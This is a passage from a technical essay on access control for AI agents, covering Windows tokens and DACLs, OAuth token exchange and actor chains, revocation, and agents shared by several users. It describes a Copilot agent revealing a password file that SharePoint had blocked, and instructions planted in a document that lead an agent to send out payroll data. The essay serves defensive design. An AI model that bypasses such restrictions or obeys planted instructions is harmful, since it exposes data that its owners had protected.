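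This is the best of the three for an agent, but the list covers a whole service. Once the file server accepts the agent as a delegate for Alice, the agent can open every file there that she can, even if the company wanted to give it only one folder.

### Whose rights should count?

When the agent acts for Bob, the company can have Windows check the agent's rights, Bob's rights or both. Requiring both limits the agent to actions that it and Bob are each allowed to take, as in AppContainer's check.

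Suppose the agent has read and write access to payroll.xlsx because Alice uses the agent for the payroll. The company also lets it read design.docx but wants only people to edit the designs. The first digit again stands for writing and the second for reading.

| File | Bob | Agent | Use the agent's rights | Use Bob's rights | Require both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| payroll.xlsx | 00 | 11 | 11 | 00 | 00 |
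| design.docx | 11 | 01 | 01 | 11 | 01 |

If Windows checks only the agent's rights, Bob can use the agent to read or change the salaries, which is the same problem as in the compiler example. Checking only Bob's rights protects the payroll but lets the agent edit design.docx, which the company had ruled out. Only the last column gives the right result for both files.

A service with its own account can apply this rule without AppContainer. It first opens the file under its own token to check whether Windows allows the request, then closes it. Next, it impersonates Bob, reopens the file and works only through the new handle.

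Siu and colleagues recommend that the agent act with the user's permissions, which is enough to stop a confused deputy but not to limit the agent. If Bob owns design.docx, an agent with his rights can rewrite the file's DACL, just as an agent running under Alice's token could rewrite the DACL of a file she owns. Surapani and colleagues observe that a user may ask for something the company prohibits, and that a company may give an agent tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use. The agent's half of the check blocks the prohibited request, and the user's half blocks the use of those tools.

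### A password file in SharePoint

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows what can go wrong when an assistant relies mainly on the user's rights. It searches a company's documents and uses only those the user has permission to view. In May 2025, the security firm Pen Test Partners described a test of a client's site on SharePoint, where companies keep shared documents. The tester found a file of passwords beside an encrypted spreadsheet of very sensitive information, but SharePoint blocked him from opening or downloading the password file. When he asked the site's Copilot agent for the file instead, it printed the contents, including the passwords that unlocked the spreadsheet.

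The tester's account formally had permission to view the file, but something had blocked every way of opening it in the browser, and the firm was still investigating the cause. The agent may therefore have stayed within the account's formal rights while bypassing a restriction that SharePoint enforced elsewhere. The firm also found that users could copy text out of the chat. This defeats a SharePoint permission that, according to SCL's *Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint*, lets people view a document but not download it.

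Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) replied that companies could already prevent this by correcting the permissions on their documents, applying a data-loss policy to Copilot and limiting its access to confidential sites. That seems right. The last two measures restrict Copilot instead of the user, so they supply the agent's half of the check.

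Correcting the permissions is harder than it sounds. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that many employees can see far more than anyone intended, through old groups, public links and sites shared with the whole company. This mattered less when finding a sensitive file took hours of searching, and Bob's rights were tolerable partly because he would never use most of them. Michael Bargury told John that "agents don't get frustrated or tired", and the argument is sound even though his company, Zenity, sells security software for agents.

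Having separate checks on the agent and the user also helps when one check fails. In February 2026, Microsoft admitted that a coding error had let Copilot summarise emails marked confidential, despite policies meant to block it. The check on the agent had failed, but the emails were in the users' own Sent and Drafts folders, so Copilot wasn't showing people each other's mail.

The check on the user's permissions can also fail if the agent relies on an old copy of them. Knostic, another security company, found that Copilot could reveal details of a file after a user had lost access to it, probably because Copilot's records were slow to update. Microsoft has since fixed this. An agent that opens the original file as Bob avoids the problem because Windows checks the file's current access control list.

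### What the double check doesn't catch

Requiring both Alice and the agent to have rights to a file restricts which files the agent can open, but not its reasons for opening them. Both are allowed to read payroll.xlsx, so an instruction planted in design.docx can still get the agent to send out the payroll while it works for Alice.

The rule also has no effect on advice. In March 2026, a Meta employee asked on an internal forum for help with an engineering problem, and an AI agent posted a solution. According to The Guardian (2026), the employee carried it out and exposed a large amount of user and company data to Meta's engineers for two hours. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data and that a person could have given equally bad advice. The employee made the change, so a check on the agent's access to the data wouldn't have prevented the exposure.

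### Tasks that need more than the user's rights

Sometimes the agent legitimately needs a right that Bob lacks. For example, it should keep a log of what it did for him, and he shouldn't be able to edit that log. The compiler needed the same kind of right to write its STAT file. A strict rule that allowed an action only if both Bob and the agent had the right to do it would stop the agent from writing to the log.

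The company can make an exception for housekeeping, as NT services do when they revert to their own token. For the compiler, the exception is easy to define because the name STAT was fixed in the code. In an agent, the model picks most file names, and Bob's request influences its choices, so the exception should cover only files that the surrounding program chooses without the model. That program can write the log, but the model shouldn't have a general tool for writing to the log folder.

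Bob's budget figure is a harder case, because the company may be willing to let him know the average salary in Finance even though he can't open payroll.xlsx. A system that requires both sets of rights would deny the request, since the agent would have to read the file for him.

A developer can solve this with a separate tool, average_salary, that runs under its own account and can read the payroll file. Bob and the agent both need permission to call the tool, but not to read the file. The tool accepts a department name and returns one number. It is itself a deputy with rights that Bob lacks, so it must not accept a file name or a formula from the caller.

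Even then, the average can reveal one person's salary, as it would if Alice were the only person in Finance. The developer could have the tool refuse any department with fewer than, say, ten people, but no access control entry on payroll.xlsx can express a rule about results. Each such tool also takes time to write and review, so the company will probably build them only for common requests.

### Work with no user present

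Alice might want the payroll summary ready at six every Monday morning, before she signs in. The agent then has no fresh proof that it is acting for her. It could use its own rights, but the job would still run after Alice moved to a department with no access to the payroll. Storing her password would be worse, since anyone who obtained it could do everything she can.

Windows Server 2003 introduced a third option called protocol transition. The agent asks the central Kerberos service for a ticket in Alice's name without presenting any credential of hers. It can then use constrained delegation to reach the file server as Alice. A domain administrator has to set a special flag on the agent's account first, because the agent could just as easily request a ticket for the finance director, unless an administrator had marked the director's account as one that services can't delegate.

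Resource-based delegation doesn't use this flag, so Microsoft added two SIDs that let the target service make the distinction itself. One indicates that the user proved her identity with her own credentials. The other, S-1-18-2, indicates that a service merely asserted it. Administrators can use both in ordinary access lists, so the list on payroll.xlsx could become:

1. Deny Service Asserted Identity 10 (write)
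2. Allow Finance 01 (read)
3. Allow Alice 10 (write)

At six in the morning, the agent requests 01 as Alice. The deny entry doesn't overlap with the request, and the Finance entry grants it. If the agent requests 11, Windows refuses at the first line. Alice can still edit the file later that day by signing in with her own credentials. The deny entry might also block some of the agent's daytime work, because an agent that signs her in through a web page instead of Kerberos may have to assert her identity then too.

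This uses NT's lists well and keeps the user's half of the check up to date. If Alice has left Finance by Monday and lost her own entry, the job fails, as it should. But the ticket doesn't record the job she scheduled. The file server can verify that a trusted service used her name, but it has to rely on that service's claim that she wanted the summary.

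## Passing authority down a chain, and taking it back

Suppose Alice asks the office agent to compare payroll.xlsx with the records of an outside company that pays the salaries. The office agent opens the file itself and starts a sub-agent, Fetcher, which calls the payroll company's API to get the records. The company knows Alice, but the request comes from Fetcher, a program she has never heard of, which works for the office agent, which works for her.

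To use the API, Fetcher needs an OAuth token, a credential it sends with each request. This is separate from the Windows access token. An authorisation server issues the OAuth token, and the API uses its contents to decide what to allow.

### Exchanging one token for another

The office agent could give Fetcher a copy of its own OAuth token. Fetcher would then have all the agent's rights at the payroll company, and the API couldn't tell the two apart. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a better method, known as RFC 8693. Fetcher asks the authorisation server for a new token and supplies:

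- a subject token, which identifies the person it is working for
- an actor token, which identifies Fetcher itself
- the service it wants to use and the scope it needs there

Assume for now that the payroll company accepts tokens from the authorisation server at Alice's company. The new token might contain the following, with readable values in place of web addresses and numeric timestamps:

```
{
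  "sub":   "alice",
  "aud":   "payroll-api",
  "scope": "payslips.read",
  "exp":   "10:50",
  "act": {
    "sub": "fetcher",
    "act": { "sub": "office-agent" }
  }
}
```

Alice is the token's subject, and the token works only at the payroll API. The outer "act" claim names Fetcher as the current actor, and the one nested inside it names the office agent, which acted earlier. Alice can read and change payslips, but this token only allows reading them.

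The API can now require both Alice and Fetcher to have permission, as in the double check for a single agent. It can't also check the office agent, because Jones and colleagues treat earlier actors as "informational only" and require services to ignore them when deciding on access. Suppose the company has barred the office agent from payslips but lets Fetcher read them. An instruction planted in design.docx could get the office agent to use Fetcher as a confused deputy by asking it for the payslips. The API would allow the request because both Alice and Fetcher have permission.

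The authorisation server could prevent this by refusing the exchange. Alice's token can contain a "may_act" claim that names who may act for her. The server can also apply its own rules, which the standard leaves to each organisation.

A careless request can also produce a token that is too broad. If Fetcher asks for read and write access at the payroll service and a calendar, it is asking for both rights at both services. A sub-agent that needs to read payslips and write calendar entries should get two tokens, because a single token covering both tasks would also let it change the payslips.

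### When a step uses its own name

Developers can skip some or all of this. If Fetcher leaves out the actor token, the server can only issue a token that makes Fetcher look like Alice. If Fetcher has credentials of its own, it can request a new token in its own name, with no record of Alice.

| | Exchange with actor token | Exchange without actor token | Fresh token for Fetcher |
|---|---|---|---|
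| Subject | Alice | Alice | Fetcher |
| Current actor | Fetcher | not shown | not shown |
| API can check Alice's rights | yes | yes | no |
| API can tell Fetcher from Alice | yes | no | yes |

With a fresh token, Bob could start the same chain and get the same payslips, because the API would check only Fetcher's rights. The payroll company's log would name Fetcher in both cases. An investigator could try to match that log to the office's records by time, but this is unreliable when Fetcher handles several requests at once.

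South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them. If Alice denies changing a record, the log can't show whether she or an agent did it.

Sometimes an agent should act under its own name. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* gives the example of a text-message service that an agent can use but its users can't. A sub-agent that fetches Alice's payslips, however, needs to keep her name in the token.

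### Agent identities in Microsoft Entra

Entra gives each agent an identity based on a template called a blueprint. When an agent works for a signed-in user, it gets its token through an "on-behalf-of" flow, which Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes in detail:

1. Alice signs in to an application, which passes her token to the agent's blueprint.
2. The blueprint proves its own identity to Entra and gets a second token, which is tied to the particular agent.
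3. The agent sends both tokens to Entra.
4. Entra checks that the two tokens belong together and issues a new one for the service the agent wants to use.

The new token names Alice, the agent and the agent's blueprint. But Microsoft lists no claim for an earlier agent, so if Fetcher obtained a token this way, the token would show Alice and Fetcher but not the office agent. Auth0, a competitor of Entra, nests one "act" claim inside another to show the client that started the request.

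Each Entra token works for only one service, which limits the damage if someone steals it. But an agent can't itself ask Alice for consent, so an administrator approves permissions on the blueprint and the agents inherit them. If Fetcher and the office agent share a blueprint, Fetcher inherits permissions that the administrator approved for the office agent's larger job. A separate blueprint for Fetcher would avoid this.

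The system is already in wide use. Microsoft (2026) said in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its service for managing them. It also said it was extending Entra identities to agents from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. It announced controls that can restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee's own access.

Entra can check only requests that use its tokens, and Microsoft warns that an agent with an API key bypasses Entra's access policies. An agent that finds a key in a file could do the same, even if nobody meant it to have the key.

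### Crossing into another company

The payroll company will probably have its own authorisation server and accept only that server's tokens. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for this case. Fetcher first exchanges its token at Alice's company for a short-lived grant addressed to the payroll company's server. It then presents the grant to that server and receives a token for the API. The two companies must have agreed in advance to trust each other's servers.

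Either server can change the claims on the way. If the payroll company knows Alice by another name, one of the servers has to translate her name. Alice's company may also remove details that the payroll company doesn't need, such as the names of internal agents. This protects privacy but makes the payroll company's log less complete.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues leave the format of the transferred claims undefined, so the companies have to agree on what a scope such as payslips.read covers. If one thinks it means Alice's own payslips and the other thinks it means everyone's, a correctly signed token could still give Fetcher far too much access.

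By August 2026, the draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues was in the final editing queue before publication as a standard. Proposals for recording the agents in the chain are less advanced. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking them over several exchanges. They propose six formats, including one that reveals the whole chain and one that reveals only the current actor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, tries to standardize how different kinds of token describe actors. Auth0 has already adopted that draft.

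*OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes a related proposal for audit records. Inside Alice's company, a "transaction token" would record who started the task, its purpose and its parameters. The company's server would turn the token into a grant for the payroll company, leaving out the internal details. The full record would stay with Alice's company, so investigators would need the company's help to trace a request back to her task.

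### Narrowing rights at each step

Recording a chain doesn't limit what each agent in it can do. RFC 8693 lets Fetcher ask for a narrower scope, but nothing in it requires the authorisation server to narrow the scope at every step. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a system that computes the reduction itself. It combines the rights of the agent that delegates (1) with those that suit the receiving agent's role (2):

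```
resources              = R1 ∩ R2
actions                = A1 ∩ A2
kinds of data          = D1 ∩ D2
forbidden combinations = X1 ∪ X2
```

The symbol ∩ means everything that is in both sets, and ∪ means everything that is in either. Each step along the chain can therefore remove permissions or add prohibitions, but can't do the reverse.

| | Office agent | Fetcher's role | Fetcher receives |
|---|---|---|---|
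| Resources | payroll API, mail | payroll API, calendar | payroll API |
| Actions | read, write, send | read | read |
| Kinds of data | internal, confidential | confidential | confidential |
| Forbidden combinations | read with send | none | read with send |

Muruaga's system also limits quantities such as computing cost and the number of irreversible actions. Whatever a parent agent has already used counts against its sub-agents' limits. If the office agent may take five irreversible actions and has taken three, Fetcher can take at most two. Without this rule, an agent could get around its limit by starting a new sub-agent whenever it ran out.

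South describes two kinds of token, Macaroons and Biscuits, whose holder can make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. As with the old capabilities, holding the token proves authority. The office agent could instantly make a read-only copy for Fetcher, even while the authorisation server was down. But the server wouldn't know the copy existed, so the copy would be harder to cancel.

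### Tests of delegation in multi-agent systems

Most agent software leaves this work to developers. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) drew up eight requirements for safe delegation and compared them with the defaults in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three packages for building agents. They also assessed the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen | MCP |
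|---|---|---|
| Trace every step to a person's grant | no | partly |
| Narrow rights at each step | no | no |
| Tie each token to one program | no | partly |
| Use short-lived tokens | no | yes |
| Replace keys regularly | no | partly |
| Pass on revocations promptly | no | partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | no | no |
| Make decisions outside the model | no | partly |

The MCP column is less certain than it looks. In a second table, Dantuluri and Sundi rate MCP's key replacement and revocation as absent and its logging as partial. They also ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent instead of a model. They inspected the code of the other two packages and read the specification for MCP. None of the three packages is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add what is missing. With the default settings, though, a sub-agent may have as many rights as its parent.

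Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that issues narrowed tokens and checks every tool call. They tested it in 2,000 random scenarios in which an attacker had taken over a sub-agent. The sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker, compared with all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment with an ordinary shared token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

The gap between those figures is mostly due to the test setup, because the researchers chose the size of the environment and the broker allowed exactly what each small task required. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged tokens and withstood 11 attacks on its design, but a stolen token still worked if the attacker could pose as the program it belonged to. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker.

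Muruaga tested whether limits would hold after an attacker had taken over the model. Muruaga inserted a harmful tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would follow a planted instruction. On the AgentDojo tasks, attempts to send data out succeeded 75–100% of the time without Muruaga's system and never with it. The system also blocked all 544 data-stealing cases from another benchmark, InjecAgent.

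It was less effective against actions that the agent's rights allowed but its task didn't call for. Checking each action against the declared task reduced successful attempts to destroy data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and attempts to manipulate it from 90.5% to 12.1%. The checks also interfered with legitimate work, and task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

Only 99 of Muruaga's test scenarios involved delegation chains, of two to eight levels. Those scenarios support the claim that rights shrink at each level when the software works as designed. Neither study measured how often agents in real companies pass on too much authority.

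### Alice leaves Finance at 10:00

A chain can begin with the right permissions and outlast them. Suppose the office agent runs with Alice's Windows token on the computer that holds payroll.xlsx. She doesn't own the file, and its DACL has two entries:

1. Allow Finance 01 (read)
2. Allow Alice 10 (write)

At 10:00, Alice moves to another department. The administrator removes her from the Finance group and deletes the second entry.

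| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | Alice signs in | her Windows token lists Finance |
| 09:45 | the agent opens payroll.xlsx for 11 | the handle records 11 |
| 09:50 | Fetcher gets a one-hour OAuth token | it expires at 10:50 |
| 10:00 | the administrator removes Alice's rights | the agent and Fetcher keep working |
| 10:05 | the agent changes a salary | allowed through the open handle |
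| 10:10 | the agent closes the file and asks for 11 again | refused |
| 10:11 | the agent asks for 01 | allowed through the Finance entry |
| 10:30 | Fetcher requests payslips | allowed |
| 10:50 | Fetcher's token expires | it needs a new one |
| 13:00 | Alice signs out and back in | her new Windows token doesn't list Finance |

The 10:05 change succeeds because Windows checks the DACL only when a program opens a file. By 10:10 the agent has closed its handle and must open the file again, so Windows checks the new DACL and refuses the write because no entry allows it. The 10:11 read request still succeeds because Alice's token keeps the group memberships it had when she signed in at 08:30, despite the administrator's later change to the group.

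Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that if a system stores the result of a check, it must update that result when someone's authority changes. Here, NT stores two such results, the group membership in the token and the rights in the handle, and updates neither while the agent is working.

If the administrator is in a hurry, she can add a deny entry for Alice to the file. Alice's token always contains her own SID, so the entry would have stopped the agent at 10:11. The entry wouldn't have closed the handle that was open at 10:05. To close it, the administrator has to end the agent's process or, on a file server, force the file closed.

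An agent's developer can help by having the agent open a file separately for each tool call and close it immediately afterwards. The agent in the example would then have lost write access on its first attempt after 10:00. Its read access would still have depended on the old token, so a long-running agent also needs to sign in again from time to time.

### Ending access early

Fetcher's token causes a similar delay. Microsoft describes the problem in Azure DevOps, its service for software teams, where tokens generally last an hour. When an administrator deletes a user's account, the change can take up to an hour to reach the service unless there is a faster way to pass it on. The sample token in Microsoft's documentation for agents is valid for about eight hours.

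Shorter token lifetimes are the simplest remedy. With a five-minute token, Fetcher would lose access by 10:05, as long as the authorisation server had a record of Alice's move and did not renew the token. This would require twelve token requests an hour instead of one.

A chain can defeat short lifetimes, however. Under RFC 8693, the new token's expiry need not depend on the old one's. If a token expires at 10:40 and Fetcher exchanges it at 10:39 for another one-hour token, access continues until 11:39, and another sub-agent could then extend it again. The server can prevent this with one rule:

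```
new expiry = the earlier of:
    the old token's expiry
    the current time + the normal lifetime
```

Refresh tokens, which a program can use to get new tokens without the user, have the same weakness. Microsoft supports them for agents that work in the background. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise the second company's server against issuing them, because the agent could keep using that server after Alice's company had revoked its access.

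Alternatively, the API could check the token with the authorisation server on every call. Fetcher would then lose access on its first call after 10:00, if the server had the new information. But each call would take longer, and when the API couldn't reach the server, it would have to either reject every call or accept tokens it couldn't check.

Microsoft mainly uses a third method, continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies services when something important changes. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), a service can then reject a token that hasn't expired. This works well for a deleted account but less well for Alice, who has only changed department. The software company AdminDroid notes that changes to group membership can take up to a day to take effect.

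Coverage for programs that use their own identities is also narrow. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it applies only to requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's main API for workplace data, and the events it covers include disabling or deleting the program's identity. DeCock describes a standard for notices between companies, with eight types of security event. In summer 2026, the standard's working group recommended a stricter version to help different companies' products work together.

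None of this necessarily cancels tokens further down a chain. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the office agent's token may leave Fetcher's valid. Cascading revocation needs a record of which token came from which, and a check such as this:

```
valid(token):
    if token has expired or is revoked: return NO
    if token has no parent: return YES
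    return valid(token.parent)
```

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker refuses a token if someone has revoked its parent token. This is practical when one company runs the whole chain. When the chain crosses companies, the payroll API would need access to the revocation records at Alice's company, or that company would need to notify it of the revocation.

| Method | When Fetcher loses access | Main drawback |
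|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 10:50 | nearly an hour of old rights |
| Five-minute token | by 10:05 | frequent renewals |
| Check on every call | first call after 10:00 | depends on the server being available |
| Cascading revocation | when the API learns of the revocation | needs a record of the whole chain |

South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for tokens that agents can narrow without contacting a server, and suggests limiting how many times a token can be used as well as how long it lasts. An agent can make thousands of calls in five minutes, but with a ten-call token it can make at most ten, even if the revocation arrives late.

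For Alice's company, short-lived tokens with the expiry rule seem like the best starting point, because they work even when a notice gets lost. Checking every call is worth the extra delay for payments and other actions that nobody can undo.

### Sub-agents left running

A sub-agent can also keep running after the agent that started it stops. If the office agent crashes at 10:00, Fetcher can keep calling the API even if nobody is waiting for its results. Windows doesn't automatically end a program's child processes when the program stops. A developer can put them in a job, a group of processes that Windows can end together, but a job can only include processes on one computer.

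Disabling the office agent's identity in Entra doesn't solve the problem either. Microsoft says disabling one agent leaves the others unaffected. If Fetcher has its own identity, the administrator has to know that it exists and disable it too. She can disable a whole blueprint instead, but that may stop agents doing useful work for other people.

Sub-agents that use tokens in their own names are the hardest to notice. These tokens don't name Alice, so Fetcher could keep collecting payslips every night for months after she left the company, and an administrator reviewing her account would find no sign of it.

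The company can guard against this by making Fetcher's access depend on its parent, the office agent. Fetcher would get five-minute tokens that only the office agent could renew. If the office agent stopped at 10:00, Fetcher would lose access by 10:05 without anyone having to find it. Jobs that need to run unattended could have a named owner and an end date.

When the company retires an agent for good, cancelling its tokens isn't enough. South recommends deleting the agent's identity and notifying all connected services so that they can remove the agent from their access lists. Otherwise the agent's registration and old permissions could remain available to an attacker.

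This is harder if Fetcher passes part of its job to an agent at the payroll company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of system: those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations run under shared rules, and those with no central authority. Alice's company can shut down every agent in the first kind. In the second, it can stop issuing tokens to the payroll company's agent, but only the payroll company can switch that agent off.

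## Acting for several people at once

Suppose Alice and Bob start a conversation with the office agent together. They ask it to write a cost summary for a new product, and to revise design.docx if the product is over budget. The agent needs the salaries in payroll.xlsx, which Bob can't read, and it may have to edit design.docx, which Alice can't change. Windows checks a thread against one access token at a time, and a token names one user. The company therefore has to decide how to combine their rights.

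### Four ways to combine their rights

Three files and two rights, reading and writing, make six pairs. Alice has five of them and Bob has four. In this table, the first digit again stands for writing and the second for reading. The table leaves out any limits on the agent itself.

| File | Alice | Bob | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| payroll.xlsx | 11 | 00 | 11 | 00 |
| design.docx | 01 | 11 | 11 | 01 |
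| summary.docx | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Number of pairs | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Under the union, the agent can do whatever either person can. The company gets this result if it gives the agent's own account read and write access to all three files. The agent can then finish the job, but it can also put individual salaries in summary.docx, where Bob will read them, or change a salary because Bob asked.

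Under the intersection, the agent can do only what both people can. A program could arrange this with a restricted token, by adding Bob's SIDs to a copy of Alice's token as restricting SIDs. This protects the salaries, but the agent can't read the payroll, so it can't work out the cost. It also can't edit design.docx, although Bob can. The intersection tends to shrink as the group grows. If ten people could each open a random 90% of the company's files, only about 35% of the files would be open to all ten. Colleagues' rights overlap more than that in practice, but an agent in a busy chat channel could still have access to very little.

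The agent could instead switch identities, impersonating Alice when she sends a message and Bob when he does. It can then read the payroll for her and edit the design for him. But with each new message, the model also receives the earlier conversation, including the results of earlier tool calls, as part of its context. Changing the thread's token removes nothing from that context.

| Time | Request | Token | Windows check | Outcome |
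|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Alice wants the total Finance salary bill | Alice's | read payroll.xlsx: allowed | the salaries enter the context |
| 10:02 | Bob wants to know who in Finance earns most | Bob's | none | the agent can answer from the context |

If the agent tried to open the payroll file again at 10:02, Windows would refuse. But the agent already has the figures, so it doesn't need the file.

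The last option is to run a separate instance of the agent for each person, with its own token and context. Bob's instance never receives the salaries, so it can't reveal them. But neither instance can do the whole job, because Alice's can't edit the design and Bob's can't read the payroll. Alice and Bob would have to pass results to each other through summary.docx, roughly as they did before they had an agent.

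### Leaks that pass every check

Under the union, Windows allows every step that gets the salaries to Bob, because the access control list on payroll.xlsx controls only who can open that file. Alice could always have copied the salaries into summary.docx herself, but she would have known she was doing it, whereas now the model chooses which figures to include.

A stricter check on each step doesn't necessarily help. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor can't prevent every leak if it ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends. Data can always leak to a destination that the agent is allowed to use and the wrong person can see. The payroll data could leak this way into summary.docx.

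The company can do better than any of the four policies by treating reading and writing differently. Reading a file brings its contents into the conversation, so everyone in the conversation should have the right to read it. Writing doesn't reveal the file to the participants, so the right of the person who asked can be enough:

```
read a file:      every participant may read it
write to a file:  the person asking may write to it
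```

The agent could then edit design.docx whenever Bob asked. It still couldn't open the payroll file, so Alice would have a private instance calculate the total, then check the figure herself and add it to summary.docx, where the agent could use it in the joint conversation. This would take her a few minutes, but a person would decide what leaves the payroll file.

The rule should count anyone who reads the agent's output as a participant. If a contractor can open summary.docx but not design.docx, the agent could reveal the design to her by quoting it in the summary. People can also join late. If Alice has the agent read the payroll at nine and at ten invites Bob, who isn't allowed to read it, the salaries are already in the context. Hiding the earlier messages from Bob's screen doesn't remove the salaries from the context, so the safe course is to start a new conversation when he arrives.

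### Lists that name combinations of people

An ordinary Windows entry contains one SID. If the SID identifies a group that includes Alice and Bob, either of them satisfies the entry. An ordinary entry cannot require both of them together, or apply to the agent only when it is working for Alice.

Researchers at Digital Equipment Corporation developed a theory of such combinations shortly before Microsoft released NT. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, call them compound principals. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, develop the underlying logic, including a formal language for access lists. In this logic, to "say" something includes making a request, and three combinations matter for agents:

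```
A and B      says s  if A says s and B says s
A quoting B  says s  if A says that B says s
B for A      is B acting for A, with the agreement of both
```

Quoting is the weakest of the three. An agent that reports "Bob wants this file deleted" is quoting Bob. He may have asked for that, or the model may have misread the conversation or followed a planted instruction. The program around the model should therefore identify the sender by his login, not by the model's account of what he wanted.

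To establish "B for A", Alice (A) must delegate to the agent (B), and the agent's software must explicitly accept. Lampson and colleagues require the acceptance because the agent adds its own authority to hers, which it shouldn't do by accident. In their system, a delegation expires after about thirty minutes unless Alice's computer renews it.

In the theory, one principal "speaks for" another if a statement by the first counts as a statement by the second. Alice speaks for the Finance group because she is a member. Lampson and colleagues give the example of a file whose access control list requires a joint request from a member of their research centre and a manager. If Abadi, a member, and Burrows, a manager, ask together to read the file, the request succeeds.

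The company could use the same idea for payroll.xlsx:

```
allow read:  (Office Agents for Finance) and (Office Agents for Engineering)
```

To test a request against this entry, the system applies three rules:

- Each part of the entry joined by "and" must have a matching part in the request.
- Two parts containing "for" match only if they have the same number of names, and each name in the request speaks for the name in the same position in the entry.
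- One name speaks for another if they are the same or if a chain of group memberships connects them.

| Request from | Finance part | Engineering part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent for Alice, and agent for Bob | matches | matches | read |
| agent for Alice | matches | no match | refused |
| agent for Bob | no match | matches | refused |
| Alice and Bob, without the agent | no match | no match | refused |

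The last request fails because the entry "Office Agents for Finance" combines two names, while "Alice" is only one. For the same reason, an entry that names only Alice would not admit an agent working for her. The list can now give Alice one set of rights and her agent another, which solves the problem of an agent that runs with her token. The log also improves, because each decision comes with a formal proof that the system can store as a record of who made the request and why it succeeded.

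Compound entries don't keep the salaries from Bob, however. Suppose the list also has an entry that lets the agent read the payroll for Alice alone:

```
allow read:  office-agent for Alice
```

The joint request also satisfies this entry, because it contains a matching part for Alice and the rules ignore the part for Bob. A joint request therefore gets at least the union of what Alice and Bob would each get alone. That makes sense for approvals, since Bob's signature shouldn't make a request weaker, but it is wrong for secrets, since Bob's presence in the conversation is a reason to refuse.

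A deny entry could block access from conversations that include Bob, but Lampson and colleagues found denial difficult in their system. A person can have several names or keys, and the system can't be certain that somebody is not in a group, because an attacker might have hidden the membership certificate. The system would check even a reliable deny entry only when the agent opened the file, so the entry would have no effect if Bob joined the conversation afterwards.

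Fifty researchers at Digital used a system based on the theory as their normal means of authentication. It supported roles and delegation, but in 1992 its access lists did not yet accept the compound names that the theory allowed. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes how groups, roles and delegations were built into an operating system, where programs could use them through a small set of functions.

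Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research, took another approach. Wobber, Yumerefendi and colleagues (2007), in *Authorizing Applications in Singularity*, made the identity of an application part of the principal and turned access lists into patterns that principals could match. A principal could record the chain of programs that led to a request. In simplified form, an entry on payroll.xlsx might be:

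```
allow read:  Alice > office-agent > Fetcher
```

If another program started Fetcher and Fetcher then asked for the file, the chain wouldn't match. This improves on the OAuth tokens in the payroll company example, where the API must ignore every agent before the last. A pattern could also accept any sub-agent that the office agent starts, so an administrator wouldn't need to know all their names.

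But each program in a chain starts the next, and Alice and Bob are both at the beginning. Patterns of this kind therefore suit delegation through sub-agents better than a conversation with two users. They also don't protect the contents of payroll.xlsx once Fetcher has read it.

### Shared agents in current standards

More than thirty years after the work at Digital, the common standards for online services are still designed for one user per request. An exchanged OAuth token can list several agents that acted for Alice, but it has no standard field for Bob as a second requester.

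In the OpenID Foundation's 2025 paper, South describes agents that work in shared codebases and chat channels, where people have different permissions but a common goal. The paper concludes that OAuth may not be enough when an agent has to apply several people's permissions at once, and that "no popular protocol exists to support shared agents".

One of Bucci and colleagues' requirements for delegation would partly solve this problem. They want delegation to be "composable", so that a program can use permissions from different people in one request. Alice could give the agent permission to read the payroll, and Bob could give it permission to edit the design. The agent would present both permissions when it copied a figure from the payroll into the design. This is safer than a permanent union of their permissions, because each person grants only what the task needs and can withdraw it separately.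 But the figure still ends up in a file that Bob can read, so Alice has to understand that by letting the agent read the payroll, she is also deciding to share the figure with Bob.

### What a shared agent remembers

Many agents also keep notes that outlast a conversation. The software searches these notes when a new request arrives and adds the relevant ones to the context. Without access rules on these notes, Bob could get a payroll figure from the agent weeks after Alice's conversation ended.

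*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey from March 2026, found that software for running several agents usually either gave them all one shared memory, which leaked private information, or gave each its own, which kept them from learning from one another. The survey called access control lists for notes in ordinary language "a natural but unexplored solution", though "unexplored" was a slight overstatement because a team at Accenture had tried something close to it the year before.

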